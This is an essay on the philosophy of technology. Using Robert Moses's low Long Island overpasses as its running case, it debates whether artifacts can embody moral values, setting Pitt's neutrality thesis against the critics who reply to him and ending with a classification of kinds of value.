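# Can technical artifacts embody values, and can learning AI systems lose them?

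## Technical artifacts, functions and values

Philosophers of technology disagree about whether the things people make can be morally good or bad. On one view, a hammer, a road or a computer program is only an instrument, and moral praise and blame belong only to the people who make and use it. On the opposing view, designers can build a moral value such as safety or privacy into the thing itself, and a fair judgement of it has to take that value into account. Engineers speak of "privacy by design" and "ethics by design", phrases that make literal sense only if a design can embody a value. The best-known case in the dispute is a set of low road bridges on Long Island, New York.

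### The low overpasses of Long Island

Some two hundred low overpasses cross the Long Island parkways, which are landscaped roads for pleasure driving, and some leave as little as nine feet of clearance at the curb. According to the political theorist Langdon Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), Robert Moses, the official behind much of New York's public building from the 1920s to the 1970s, deliberately had them built low to keep twelve-foot buses off the parkways. White families with cars could drive to Jones Beach, Moses's celebrated public park, while poor and Black New Yorkers, who mostly depended on public transit, had a much harder time getting there. Moses also vetoed a rail extension to the beach.

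Winner used the story of Moses's bridges to argue against the common view that a tool is neutral until somebody uses it well or badly. The exclusion results from the height of the arches, not from anything drivers do when they pass under them, and it outlasts the man who ordered it. Winner therefore wrote that many of Moses's structures "embody a systematic social inequality". A second example was Cyrus McCormick II's reaper factory in Chicago, which installed molding machines in the 1880s for about $500,000. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and the factory gave them up after three years, by which time McCormick had used them to break the skilled molders' union. Winner also held that such effects need not be intended, since the buses, sidewalks and buildings that shut disabled people out of public life came mostly from neglect.

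Winner took the history of the bridges from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, *The Power Broker*. In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, the sociologist Bernward Joerges (1999) traced Caro's account to two interviews. Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses, told Caro about the instruction to build low. Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, described measuring a bridge with a yardstick decades later and inferring the motive from its height. Joerges knew of no earlier source for Moses's intention, and there were more ordinary explanations for the height. Parkways across the United States excluded buses and trucks, a custom dating from nineteenth-century carriage drives, and higher bridges would have cost much more. Long Island also had a railway and a dense network of ordinary roads, so the parkways were never the only way to its beaches, contrary to some retellings of Winner's story.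 Joerges concluded that Moses "could hardly have let buses on his parkways", whatever he wanted.

The ban on buses is a weaker objection than it seems. Caro has recalled Shapiro explaining that legislation already kept buses off the parkways, and that the bridges were built low as well because a bridge is harder to change than a law. *Path Dependence* (Ein Habar, 2023) likewise treats the bridges as a physical constraint that enforces a legal one. The bridges are still too low for some coaches. In April 2018, a coach full of students hit an overpass on the Southern State Parkway, and dozens of people were hurt.

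Woolgar and Cooper (1999) replied to Joerges's article in the same issue of the journal with *Do artefacts have ambivalence?*, which ends with a bus timetable. Berry (2015) recounted on a mailing list for historians of computing that they had discussed with the editor publishing the timetable alone, as "the shortest definitive refutation ever published". Buses did run to Jones Beach, and North Shore Bus Co.'s *Jones Beach State Park* (1937), a folded summer timetable, lists services from Flushing, Mineola and Hempstead. But Caro had not denied this. In the passage of the biography reproduced in NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges*, Caro wrote that the buses took local roads, which made the trip "discouragingly long and arduous". A timetable therefore refutes only the version of the story in which no bus could reach the beach.

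Woolgar and Cooper called the tale an urban legend that nobody can settle, and they warned against assuming that anyone had established Moses's true intentions. They did not claim to have refuted anything. Joerges (1999), in *Scams Cannot be Busted*, replied that his own version was not definitive either, and that he had deliberately chosen revisionist sources.

Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell University, later gathered better physical evidence. He had long doubted the story, according to the opening of his 2017 article on Bunk, *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)*. He measured the 20 original bridges on the stretch of the Southern State Parkway that led toward Jones Beach, along with 20 bridges on three parkways of the same period in Westchester County, north of the city. *The low-down on Robert Moses and the Southern State* (Braverman, 2017)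 reports an average clearance of 2.73 meters on Moses's road, eastbound, against 2.94, 3.08 and 3.13 meters on the others. Campanella concluded that Shapiro had been right.

The measurements show that Moses built lower than his contemporaries did, which gives Shapiro's testimony some support, but they do not establish why. Kenneth Jackson, a historian at Columbia University, still rejects the story. In an e-mail that History News Network's *Fact Check* quotes, he cites the landscape architect in charge of the bridges' design, who attributed their height to cost. City Journal's *A Bridge Too Far* adds that most of the people whom low bridges would have kept out in the late 1920s and 1930s were working-class, so even a deliberate policy need not have been racial. A twelve-foot bus is 3.66 meters high, which is more than the average clearance on any of the four parkways, so it is less obvious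 that Moses needed unusually low bridges to keep buses out. The averages do not settle which buses could pass where, though, because an arch leaves more room in the middle of the road than at the curb.

The history of the bridges does not settle whether they embody a value. Even if Caro was right in every detail, one can still hold that the wrong lay entirely with Moses, and that the bridges are just stone and brick at a certain height. If they were instead built low only to save money, they still stop tall vehicles, and someone might think this fact about them deserves a moral judgement. Making progress requires an account of what kind of thing a bridge is, and of what it would be for such a thing to have a value.

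### Structure, function and use plan

Winner belongs to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* calls the humanities branch of the field. Philosophers in this branch ask how technology bears on politics, culture or morality, and tend to treat technology itself as a black box. Those in the analytic branch, which emerged in the 1960s, study how engineers design things and what sort of things result. Much of what follows relies on two ideas from the analytic branch.

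On the "dual nature" account, a technical artifact is, roughly, a physical object that people designed to fulfil a practical function. It needs both the object and the function, so a heap of masonry that serves no purpose is not a technical artifact, however much labor went into it, and neither is a function with no physical object to carry it out. Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes, philosophers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, rely on this account in their chapter "Can Technology Embody Values?" in Kroes and Verbeek's *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts* (2014).

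An artifact's physical structure and its function are different kinds of property. The span, weight and height of an overpass are intrinsic features, which it has regardless of anything else in the world. Its function is to carry one road over another. The structure has to be capable of this, but the overpass has that function only because certain people intended it to. A natural rock arch of exactly the same shape, with a road running across the top by chance, would have the structure but not the function. Whose intentions count is debatable. Van de Poel and Kroes assume that the designers' intentions, rather than the users', make an object the kind of artifact it is.

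If human purposes are part of what makes something an artifact, then, as Kroes and Verbeek note in their introduction, we cannot wholly separate it from the ends and values behind those purposes. So we cannot quickly dismiss the idea that artifacts embody values on the grounds that they are only matter, which hardly anyone thinks is morally good or bad in itself. But any value a thing has as an artifact will be extrinsic, meaning that the value depends on the thing's relations to other things, in this case people.

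The other idea is the use plan, which comes from the philosophers Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas. A use plan is the designers' description of how people are to use an artifact to reach a goal, and proper use means following that plan. The plan for an overpass, which is so familiar that nobody writes it down, is that drivers on the upper road cross over and drivers on the lower road pass beneath. Someone who shelters under it from the rain or hangs a banner from it is also using the overpass, but not according to the plan. For Houkes and Vermaas, an object is a technical artifact only if it has a place in such a plan, so on their account too, being an artifact depends partly on an object's relation to people.

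The concept of a use plan lets philosophers separate what an artifact is for from what people happen to do with it. This distinction helps answer the objection that any object can be put to good or bad use. It also makes the Moses story look odd, because drivers don't use the bridge to keep buses away. If that was the aim, it lay outside the bridge's ordinary use plan.

### Values, norms and what people happen to value

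Van de Poel and Kroes divide the normative domain into an evaluative part, which concerns what is good or bad, and a deontic part, which concerns what to do, believe or aim for. Values belong to the evaluative part. They are varieties of goodness, and they include truth, beauty and efficiency as well as moral goodness. Reasons, norms and duties belong to the deontic part, where the judgements are "right" and "wrong". A reason is weaker than a duty, because a duty depends on the balance of all the reasons for and against. A person can therefore have some reason to act and still be free not to.

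If a thing is valuable, people have reason to respond to it favorably, for instance by protecting, admiring or promoting it. Philosophers disagree about whether the value explains the reasons or the reasons explain the value, and van de Poel and Kroes take no side.

The idea that a bridge can embody moral values is less strange if we distinguish values from duties. A bridge can hardly have a duty or do wrong, since duties apply only to beings that can act on them. Calling a bridge safe, beautiful or unjust is much closer to how people ordinarily talk. One can therefore hold that artifacts embody values and still hold that only people do right or wrong.

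A second distinction is between what people value and what is valuable. Writers on design often define values as whatever people find important in their lives, with an emphasis on ethics. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, accepts this as a rough description but points out that discrimination is not valuable just because some people find it important to treat others differently because of their race, gender or age. A value in the stricter sense is something that people have reason to value, whether or not they do. If Caro's account is true, Moses valued a beach without poor or Black visitors, but it would not follow that the overpasses embody a value. If they embody anything moral, it is what philosophers call a disvalue, the negative counterpart of a value.

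### Designing for values

Such questions mattered at Delft because the method of value sensitive design depends on the answers. Batya Friedman and colleagues have developed this method since the 1980s, at first for computer systems, to bring moral values into the design process early and systematically. Van de Poel uses "design for values" as an umbrella term for this and related methods.

Such a project begins by identifying the people a product will affect, including those who never use it, and the values at stake. Designers can't rely only on what stakeholders say they want, since what people value may not be valuable. They then have to make each value specific enough to guide the design. Van de Poel describes a "values hierarchy" in which a general value leads to norms for the particular context, and those norms lead to design requirements. Different conceptions of the same value can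 lead to different designs, as with privacy in a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little personal data as possible and delete it after a while. If it means control, users need an interface where they can decide who sees what and change their minds later. A third conception ties privacy to the norms of a setting. Most people will share medical data with a doctor but not with an employer, so the app has to regulate the flow of data accordingly.

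Values can also conflict. A lighter car is more sustainable because it uses less energy, but it leaves less room for safety features such as airbags. Designers may trade such values off, set a minimum for each, specify one of them differently, or look for a new design that avoids the conflict.

All this effort assumes that a product can embody a value. If it couldn't, designers could still have good intentions and users could still behave well, but the product would hold no values for the method to shape. Van de Poel has a stake in the method because he proposed the values hierarchy. In the 2014 chapter, two philosophers sympathetic to the method examine whether its central assumption holds.

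### Three positions

Philosophers have taken three broad positions on the moral status of artifacts. The neutrality thesis is that artifacts carry no moral value, and only people and their uses of artifacts do. Joseph Pitt of Virginia Tech is one of its few explicit defenders. Van de Poel and Kroes defend the embodiment view, that some artifacts carry moral value because of how people designed them. A more radical view is that artifacts are moral agents of some sort, or at least share in moral agency. Bruno Latour takes this third view and puts people and things on an equal footing in a single network. Peter-Paul Verbeek also takes it, arguing that technologies help to shape how people perceive and act, as do Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who extend moral agency to computer systems that act autonomously and adapt.

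Traditional ethics does not fit comfortably with any of these. Kroes and Verbeek observe that, on the traditional view, only agents and their acts can be morally assessed, so it is a category mistake to call a speed bump morally good, a gun morally bad, or either of them morally neutral.

The debate here is over whether technical artifacts are morally neutral or can embody values. Neither side has to believe that a bridge acts or deserves blame. The question is whether any artifact can embody values, not whether all do, since a designer who wants to build privacy into an app needs only the possibility of doing so. Van de Poel and Kroes therefore state the neutrality thesis in a form that a single good counterexample would refute: "Technical artifacts cannot embody moral values."

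## The claim that technology is value-neutral, and the replies to it

Many people accept the neutrality thesis without arguing for it. In *Technology and Neutrality*, Heyndels (2023) quotes the linguist Noam Chomsky, who compared technology to a hammer that can build a house or crush a skull equally well. The mathematician Hannah Fry made the same point with GPS, which began as a tool for launching nuclear missiles and now helps deliver pizzas. In *The dangerous myth of 'neutral' technology*, Ball complains that the idea is still common despite decades of work by historians and social theorists, and that it suits researchers who would rather not think about ethics.

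Pitt did argue for the thesis, in "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill", a chapter in the same 2014 volume as van de Poel and Kroes's. The title comes from a National Rifle Association bumper sticker. He thinks the slogan is partly right, since guns do nothing by themselves, but also partly misleading, since people rarely kill with their bare hands.

Pitt's thesis is that technological artifacts "do not have, have embedded in them, or contain values". This covers values of every kind, so it is broader than the claim about moral values that van de Poel and Kroes set out to refute. By the end of the chapter he has separated three versions of it:

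- **Strong:** artifacts do not contain values.
- **Weak:** even if it makes sense to say that artifacts embody values, so many values go into each one that the claim is insignificant.
- **Agnostic:** nobody knows whether artifacts contain values, because nobody knows what a value looks like.

Pitt writes that he has mainly defended the weak version. This affects how to judge his arguments, because someone who holds only the weak version could admit that a bridge embodies values, as long as it embodies a great many.

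### What Pitt means by a value

Pitt starts with a dilemma. Any definition of "value" seems likely to make values something only humans have, in which case artifacts cannot have them merely because of how we defined the word. Alternatively, since humans make artifacts, human values influence everything we make, and calling any particular artifact value-laden is trivial. Pitt regards winning by definition as cheating, so he sets out to show why artifacts cannot have values in any meaningful way.

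Pitt defines a value as "an endorsement of a preferred state of affairs", by a person or a group, that motivates action. Unlike a goal, which is finished once somebody reaches it, a value such as honesty continues to guide people, even those who sometimes lie. Pitt imagines a dying grandmother who asks her grandchild to promise to marry Sally. The grandchild has already proposed to someone else but makes the promise anyway, because letting the grandmother die happy matters more at that moment than honesty, which the grandchild still values. As a pragmatist, Pitt takes people's actions as the evidence that they hold a value. On his view, someone who announces the goal of ending poverty but does nothing about it isn't really committed to it.

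A bridge endorses nothing and has no motives, so on this definition it has no values. Pitt noticed this problem, remarked that it might not be "too bad a result", and postponed defending the definition. The rest of his chapter relies on the definition more than it defends it. Boaz Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021), objects that Pitt risks assuming what he has to prove. Costa and Andrade, in *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts* (2024), agree and add that the definition is also circular in a second way, because calling a state of affairs "preferred" means that somebody has already valued it.

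Miller proposes that a value is any basis for ranking some states of affairs above others, which leaves open whether a material object can embody one. He also denies that values have to motivate anybody, since a person can value the beauty of mathematics without wanting to do any. Heyndels thinks Pitt could handle this example by distinguishing values that move people to act from values they only appreciate.

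Heyndels argues that Pitt's real mistake is to confuse the act of endorsing with what a person endorses. Fairness and loyalty are values, and endorsing them is something people do. We can sensibly ask whether a bridge is unfair to people who travel by bus, even though a bridge can't endorse fairness. This seems right, and it defeats the argument from the definition. Pitt's definition shows only that artifacts have no attitudes, and someone can accept that and still hold that artifacts embody values.

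### "Please point to the place where we see the value"

Pitt's best-known argument depends less obviously on the definition. Suppose Winner was right about Moses. Pitt challenges us to point to the value in a drawing of one of the overpasses. If we point to the arrow marked with the clearance, we have pointed to a distance. The drawing includes many other numbers, such as the depth of the roadbed, and Pitt sees no principled way to call one number a human value and the rest measurements. The finished bridge consists of brick, stone and pavement, and Pitt asks what color its values are and how much they weigh. He concludes that people who call a bridge racist are speaking metaphorically. They could reply that the value belongs to the bridge itself rather than to Moses, but then they would have to explain a new, "technological" kind of value, and nobody has done so.

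Miller reconstructs the argument in two premises and a conclusion:

1. An artifact embodies values in a non-trivial sense only if people can identify those values empirically from the artifact.
2. People cannot identify values empirically from artifacts.
3. So artifacts embody no values, or embody them only in a trivial sense.

Miller rejects both premises. Against the first, he argues that whether a value is present is a separate question from whether anyone can detect it. A blind woman may value excellence in archery and collect memorabilia of great archers, yet be unable to recognize an excellent archer. Values in technology often work because few people notice them. For example, bars between the seats of a city bench keep homeless people from lying down, and most people who sit there never think about the bars.

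Heyndels finds neither example convincing. The blind woman might recognize a good archer from the steadiness of the draw or from the way the archer talks about the sport. And "identifiable" need not mean identifiable by everyone. People who can program could tell from Twitter's code whether it boosts the owner's posts, even though others could not. Miller's examples involve values that are hard to identify, but to refute the premise he would need a value that is impossible to identify. Heyndels does not endorse the premise, which he considers too vague to assess until Pitt explains who must be able to identify the values. But Miller has not refuted it, so whether Pitt's argument succeeds depends largely on the second premise.

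Miller first points out that designers sometimes write their values down. The design documents for one computer game, intended to teach girls to program, named autonomy and gender equity as guiding values. Pitt can answer that the documents record only what the designers wanted. Miller's more useful reply is a sufficient condition for saying that an artifact embodies a value. The condition is met when the artifact needs certain physical features to perform a function laden with that value effectively, and nothing else would reasonably justify those features.

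This at least gives Pitt a principled way to sort the numbers on his drawing. Ordinary engineering explains the depth of the roadbed but may not explain the height of the arch. The condition also fits the furnaces of the Nazi death camps, an example Miller takes from the philosopher Eric Katz. They had more chambers than ordinary crematorium furnaces, to burn bodies faster. They had no ornament and did not keep different people's ashes apart, because no mourners would come to bury them. It is hard to think of an innocent purpose that would explain all these features.

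The overpasses fit Miller's condition much less well. Miller takes Winner's history as true for the sake of argument, but if cost or the usual ban on buses is enough to explain the low arches, the bridges do not meet the condition. They could still embody values, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary, but it would not support the most famous example in the debate. The condition also starts from a function that is already value-laden, and a defender of neutrality will deny that functions are ever value-laden. Miller has explained how to trace a value from an artifact's function to its structure, but he still needs an argument that the function was value-laden to begin with.

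Heyndels supplies part of that argument. Pitt looks for values in an object he has described only by its size, weight and material. Heyndels draws on the dual nature account to reply that this description leaves out the object's function and so cannot identify it as an artifact. A physicist could describe a broken hammer as completely as a sound one without using the idea that it is a *bad* hammer. To say that an artifact malfunctions is to judge it by a standard that comes from its function. Pitt's test would therefore rule out functions as well as values, since a hammer's function has no color or weight either. Presumably Pitt does not want to conclude that hammers have no function.

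Unlike values, which Pitt considers invisible, functions are a normal subject of research. Biologists discover what an organ does. Historians use records and interviews to establish what a builder intended, as in the dispute over Moses's bridges. Sociologists also find functions that nobody intended, such as a totem pole's role in holding a group together. Heyndels concludes that if we can identify functions empirically, we can identify moral values too. If an artifact's original purpose was morally good or bad, and most people use it for that purpose, the artifact embodies the corresponding value.

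The last step needs a little more support. Research can establish that a city installed a bench with spikes to drive homeless people away, but it cannot establish in the same way that doing so was wrong. Pitt could therefore accept everything the historians find and still insist that the moral judgement is ours, not something in the bench.

But Pitt would then have to say the same about people, since a person's honesty has no observable weight or color either. He infers what people value from what they do, so he needs a reason to reject indirect evidence for artifacts. His only reason is that artifacts do not endorse or act, which relies again on his definition. Miller makes a similar point about science. Without a good deal of theory, J. J. Thomson's evidence for the electron was little more than water drops behaving oddly near charged plates. Observation in physics involves interpretation,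 so it is unreasonable to demand that a value be visible without any.

Costa and Andrade reject the demand to find a value in the artifact. They argue that a moral statement about an object can be true even if the object has no moral property. We can judge a weapon of mass destruction by its purpose, without finding a value in it. They allow that Pitt may be right that artifacts do not embody values. His error would then be to think that we can judge artifacts morally only if they do. This would be enough for people who want to criticize weapons, but less helpful to a designer who hopes to build privacy into an app and wants to know what that consists in.

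So the argument from the blueprint does not establish the strong version of neutrality. But it is still fair to expect anyone who claims that an artifact embodies a value to explain which of its features are responsible and what evidence would count against the claim.

### The stadium and the fighter jet

Even if we could find a value in an artifact, Pitt doubts that we could tell whose it was. Some people at Virginia Tech think the university's football stadium embodies a value. For the president and alumni, that value might be the prestige of a winning team. Others see the stadium as a symbol of everything good about the university, and the players may see it as a step toward a well-paid professional career. Pitt himself thinks a stadium is a poor symbol for a place of learning. He argues that in every case the value belongs to the people looking at the building.

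Miller compares artifacts with money. A piece of paper is a five-dollar bill only because people share certain beliefs about it, but it is still a fact that it is one, and one person's disagreement cannot change this. A cross in a church carries a religious value in much the same way, whatever it means to a particular visitor. Miller admits that the stadium is less clear-cut. He adds that a building's physical form limits what people can plausibly read into it; for example, nobody would take a dozen dingy bleachers for a monument to football.

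Pitt has the stronger argument about the stadium. Money works because almost everyone agrees about it, and there may be no such agreement about what a stadium stands for. But he chose an easy example, an artifact whose supposed value is symbolic. A dike keeps the sea out whatever anyone thinks it symbolizes, so the disagreement about the stadium does not carry over to it.

Pitt's other example is the F-16 fighter jet. The US military flies these planes over the stadium before home games, which delights the crowd, but the same planes can kill. People decide how to use them. Costa and Andrade reply that Pitt confuses an artifact's use with its function, a distinction much like the one the use plan draws. The F-16 is still a weapon when crowds enjoy watching it. This answers the claim that a thing with many uses cannot be for anything in particular, but it does not settle whether being for something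 is enough to give an artifact a moral value.

### Too many values

Pitt relies most heavily on an argument that starts from a 1953 paper by the philosopher Richard Rudner. Rudner argued that scientists have to make value judgements as part of their work, because they must decide how much evidence is enough to accept a hypothesis, and this depends on how bad a mistake would be. Miller illustrates the idea with a new, cheaper method of casting concrete ceilings. Engineers who care more about safety will want to be more certain before they adopt it than engineers who care more about cost.

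Pitt extends this to every decision, since anyone who chooses one option over another will, if asked why, appeal to a value. He then imagines a company bidding for a contract to build a "whatsit". Managers decide to bid, designers argue over proposals, the client asks for modifications, and people in production and marketing make their own decisions. If values get into artifacts through decisions, the whatsit must contain a huge number of them, and singling out any one would be arbitrary. The same goes for the Long Island roads, because even if Moses wanted to keep poor people off the beaches, many others helped to build the roads, and Pitt does not see how anyone could tell which of the embedded values were Moses's.

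But a value can influence a decision without being embodied in the product. An engineer might work on a dike to pay off a mortgage, but the dike is not *for* paying off mortgages. Costa and Andrade argue that a product is characterized by its function, not by people's reasons for taking part in the project. Pitt's own example helps us tell which values are embodied. The whatsit begins with a brief that specifies what it has to do and how much it may weigh and cost. If the brief also required it to switch itself off before it could injure anyone, and it did so, we would have much better reason to say that it embodied safety than that it embodied a designer's hope of promotion.

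It also doesn't follow that an artifact with many values effectively has none. Hundreds of people with mixed motives help make a law, and we still call some laws unjust. Pitt might do better to argue that the values in an artifact always cancel out. Heyndels considers this possibility but doubts that such a calculation makes sense.

Miller answers the charge of triviality differently. He argues that values in artifacts matter because they last. Moses built his bridges when racial segregation was prevalent in the United States. Attitudes have changed a great deal since, but on Winner's account the bridges still have the effect Moses wanted. The New York subway's designers could have made it accessible to disabled passengers. To do so now, the city would have to dig up much of it and move water, power and communication lines. Replacing old systems can also mean recovering lost knowledge. In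 2016, computers from the 1970s with eight-inch floppy disks still helped to control the US nuclear arsenal.

Miller's point is a good reason to take design seriously, but not clearly a reason to reject neutrality. Pitt could agree that the subway's many stairs have lasted and will shut out wheelchair users for another century, and still call this an effect of the stairs rather than a value in them. Miller's point answers Pitt's "so what?" only for someone who already accepts that the stairs embody a value.

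A more modest form of Pitt's argument still holds. Because many people and considerations shape an artifact, we cannot infer its values simply from what one powerful person wanted. Pitt adds that the low bridges might have led manufacturers to design lower, cheaper buses, and nobody would say that those buses embody Moses's prejudices. Miller leaves open whether an artifact can embody a value while its effects work against that value. An account of embodied value has to explain which intentions behind an artifact and which of its effects count.

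### Who escapes responsibility?

Pitt also asks why anybody would want to deny neutrality. He suggests that denying it gives people an excuse, because they can blame the machine for what they did. In his example, a driver brakes for a child and the brakes fail. A person is still responsible, either the driver for neglecting to maintain the brakes, or whoever made, installed or inspected them for doing a bad job. Pitt also suggests that the critics are pushing an ideology. He calls Winner's account of how electric companies and government shut ordinary people out of decisions about nuclear power "little more than conspiracy theory run amok".

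Miller replies that neutrality provides at least as good an excuse. Arms dealers can say they only supply tools. According to an essay on the website of the think tank IEET, the neutrality thesis likewise seems to absolve inventors and engineers of responsibility for the ill effects of what they create. Miller's most serious example is Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and minister of armaments. At Nuremberg, Speer denied responsibility for the extermination of the Jews and presented himself as a man concerned with the technical side of buildings. In his memoirs, he admitted that he had exploited technicians' devotion to their work and that the apparent neutrality of technology had left them without scruples.

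Miller also disputes Pitt's claim that machines never make anyone do anything. A wall around a luxury housing complex makes the neighbors walk around it. New technology can change people's duties as well. Once photo-finish cameras became available, judging an Olympic sprint by eye was no longer good enough.

Pitt's own view does not excuse Speer. In his brakes example, he holds the machine's designers and makers responsible along with the driver. A believer in neutrality can blame engineers for building something they knew others would use for murder. Miller thinks this gives engineers too weak a reason to refuse. If a gas chamber were neutral, they would have to weigh its possible good uses against its bad ones, and an imaginative person can find some good use for almost anything. They should not build it even in an emergency, however, if it embodies an evil. Miller tests this on an imaginary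 plague of zombies and concludes that death camps would be wrong even then. Whether or not readers share his judgement, it concerns what would follow if neutrality were false and is not evidence that neutrality is false.

The same objection applies to Pitt. A thesis may be false even if people reject it for bad reasons. Costa and Andrade add that no court would accept "the machine gun made me do it", and that people who blame guns for a massacre are not trying to acquit the killer. Heyndels believes that artifacts can embody values, but holds only humans responsible for those values, including designers who were culpably ignorant of the harm they would cause. Pitt is right that we should not blame the gun. This is a reason to reject theories that treat artifacts as moral agents, but not the more limited claim that some artifacts embody values.

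### Later rounds of the debate

Pitt's position has changed little. In *Ethical Colonialism* (2004), he had already argued that the norms people find in artifacts belong to those who choose and use them. He was criticizing four philosophers who had written that the pill has a "built-in normativity". He called this colonialism because, in his view, it extends moral value to everything in the world and overlooks other kinds of value, such as those of knowledge.

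Pitt returned to the subject in "Value-Free Technology?", a four-page chapter that Robson and Tsou (2023) placed in *Technology Ethics* next to an opposing one by the philosopher David Morrow. According to Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi (2025), in *The Ethics of Technology*, Pitt argued that we cannot detect values in artifacts and that a proper definition of "value" excludes technical attributes. He had made both arguments in 2014, and the same replies apply.

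Pitt discussed a newer example, face recognition programs that work less well on Black people. According to Costa and Andrade, he attributed this to the bias of the white programmers who made them. Costa and Andrade object that the programmers need not have been biased. If they are right, the example is a problem for Pitt's view, because the programs treat some people worse than others even though there may be no one whose prejudice explains it. One could still call this a defect rather than a value. That depends on whether a value has to come from someone's intention, and people who reject neutrality don't all agree about this.

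Morrow argues that technologies change people's behavior by putting obstacles in their way or removing them, often with results that the users never intended. Social media is one of his main examples. Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi, who are among the few recent authors to side with Pitt, accept that design influences behavior but deny that this proves technology has intrinsic values. They may be right, but van de Poel and Kroes claim only that artifacts have extrinsic value. Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi also prefer Pitt's view because it is more useful for assigning responsibility, which is not a reason to think it true. Most philosophers of technology still reject neutrality, and Umbrello's *Technology Ethics* (2024) treats that rejection as a starting point.

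### Tools that make a moral difference

In *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?*, Peterson and Spahn (2010) defend neutrality more cautiously. They begin with the suicide attack on the Moscow metro in March 2010, which killed 39 people. Hardly anyone would hold the bomb responsible, yet some philosophers, including Verbeek, believe that moral agency is spread across people and artifacts.

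Verbeek argues that technologies have a kind of intentionality, partly because they direct what people do. A fountain pen is slow, so it gives a writer time to think over each sentence, while a word processor makes it easy to go back and change words. Peterson and Spahn agree that artifacts influence people, but they don't think this shows intentionality. A path through an Alpine valley also guides people in a certain direction, and we don't suppose that the path intends anything.

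Peterson and Spahn also reject the milder view of Christian Illies and Anthonie Meijers that artifacts are not agents but are morally relevant because they change people's options. On this view, a situation is better if it gives people the chance to do something good that they could not otherwise do. Peterson and Spahn imagine that the Nazis had also possessed a less harmful gas than Zyklon B but had never used it. It is absurd to think that having this option would have made the situation better. Storms and new volcanic islands also change people's options, so the view does not explain what is special about artifacts.

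Peterson and Spahn accept that the presence of an artifact can affect the moral evaluation of an action. They ask us to imagine a terrorist who presses a red button on a suitcase to blow up a city. In one case the suitcase contains an atomic bomb, and ten million people die. In the other it contains no bomb, and nothing happens. The intention and the movement of the finger are the same, but anyone who thinks that consequences matter at all will judge the two acts differently.

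They therefore reject what they call the Strong Neutrality Thesis, which denies this, and defend a Weak Neutrality Thesis. On the weak thesis, artifacts are never moral agents and never responsible for their effects, but they sometimes affect how we should evaluate what people do. Only actions, not sets of options, are right or wrong. The Weak Neutrality Thesis differs from Pitt's weak version, which concerns how many values go into an artifact.

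This version of the neutrality claim is much harder to refute than Pitt's. Peterson and Spahn can agree with Miller that a badly designed subway will exclude people for generations, and with Heyndels that every artifact has a function. They also don't need a test for detecting values. But they concede very little, because by their standard an artifact matters morally in much the same way as a boulder on a railway line, which also affects whether it is wrong to start the train.

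Most of Peterson and Spahn's arguments also concern agency, which van de Poel and Kroes do not attribute to artifacts. The two pairs actually disagree about a claim in Peterson and Spahn's abstract, that artifacts are neutral tools with at most instrumental value, meaning value as a means to something else. Peterson and Spahn do little to defend this claim beyond remarking that a wall cannot be morally good. To refute it, one would have to find an artifact that is valuable in some other way.

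## Which kind of value an artifact could have

Many people who call technology neutral, including Peterson and Spahn, grant that artifacts have instrumental value, as a good hammer does for driving nails. To find out whether artifacts could also have another kind of value, we first need to know what the other kinds are. Van de Poel and Kroes spend the first half of their chapter, *Can Technology Embody Values?* (2014), on this question. The neutrality thesis is true almost by definition on one understanding of "value", while on another, examples that have nothing to do with design would refute it. Van de Poel and Kroes therefore revise the thesis several times, looking for a version that is about technology and could be false.

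### Moore on intrinsic value

They start with G. E. Moore's view, although they don't accept it. In *The Conception of Intrinsic Value* (1922), Moore defined a kind of value as intrinsic if whether a thing has it, and how much, "depends solely on the intrinsic nature of the thing in question". A thing therefore keeps its intrinsic value whatever happens around it, and anything exactly like it has that value to the same degree.

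Moore thought that people who insist that goodness is objective usually mean that it is intrinsic, which is a stronger claim. If "better" only meant "better fitted to survive", it would be an objective fact which of two types of human being was better, but the answer might be different in other circumstances. Value of this sort would be objective without being intrinsic. An artifact's value could likewise depend on its surroundings without being a matter of opinion.

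The definition is very strict. Moore compared intrinsic value with the color of a yellow patch. Any exact copy of the patch would also be yellow, even in a universe with different laws of nature, but if the patch has a red ring around it, the copy need not have one. The function of an overpass is like the ring because it depends on something outside the overpass, namely people's intentions, so no value that depends on the function could be intrinsic.

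Moore also held that a thing's intrinsic value is not one of its intrinsic properties. A complete description of the thing would have to include all of those properties but could leave out its value. He admitted that he could not explain the difference between the two. If he was right that there is one, Pitt's failure to find a value among the measurements on an artifact's blueprint is no evidence that the artifact lacks one, because even an intrinsic value would not appear there.

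### Korsgaard's two distinctions

Christine Korsgaard's *Two Distinctions in Goodness* (1983) separates two distinctions about value. A thing's value is intrinsic if it depends only on the thing's own properties, and extrinsic otherwise. Its value is final if the thing is valuable for its own sake, and instrumental if it is valuable as a means. Moore's assumption that only things valuable for their own sake could have intrinsic value conflates the two distinctions. The assumption seems natural because a mere means gets its value from what it leads to, which lies outside it.

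Separating the contrasts allows for something to be valuable for its own sake because of its relations to other things. Korsgaard found an example in Kant, for whom happiness is good for its own sake, but only if it comes from a good will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) lists simpler candidates, such as a rare stamp and the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. The pen's value has little to do with how well it writes, and an identical pen that Lincoln never touched would not have that value.

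Van de Poel and Kroes combine the two contrasts into a table of four kinds of value, to which we can add examples:

| | Intrinsic: depends only on the thing's own properties | Extrinsic: depends on its relations to other things |
|---|---|---|
| **Final:** valuable for its own sake | Pleasure, according to many philosophers | Lincoln's pen, a rare stamp |
| **Instrumental:** valuable as a means | No agreed example | An aspirin that stops a headache |

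They leave open whether all four combinations make sense. Intrinsic instrumental value is the doubtful combination. A stone's hardness is intrinsic and helps it crack nuts, but the stone's usefulness also depends on there being nuts and people who want to open them.

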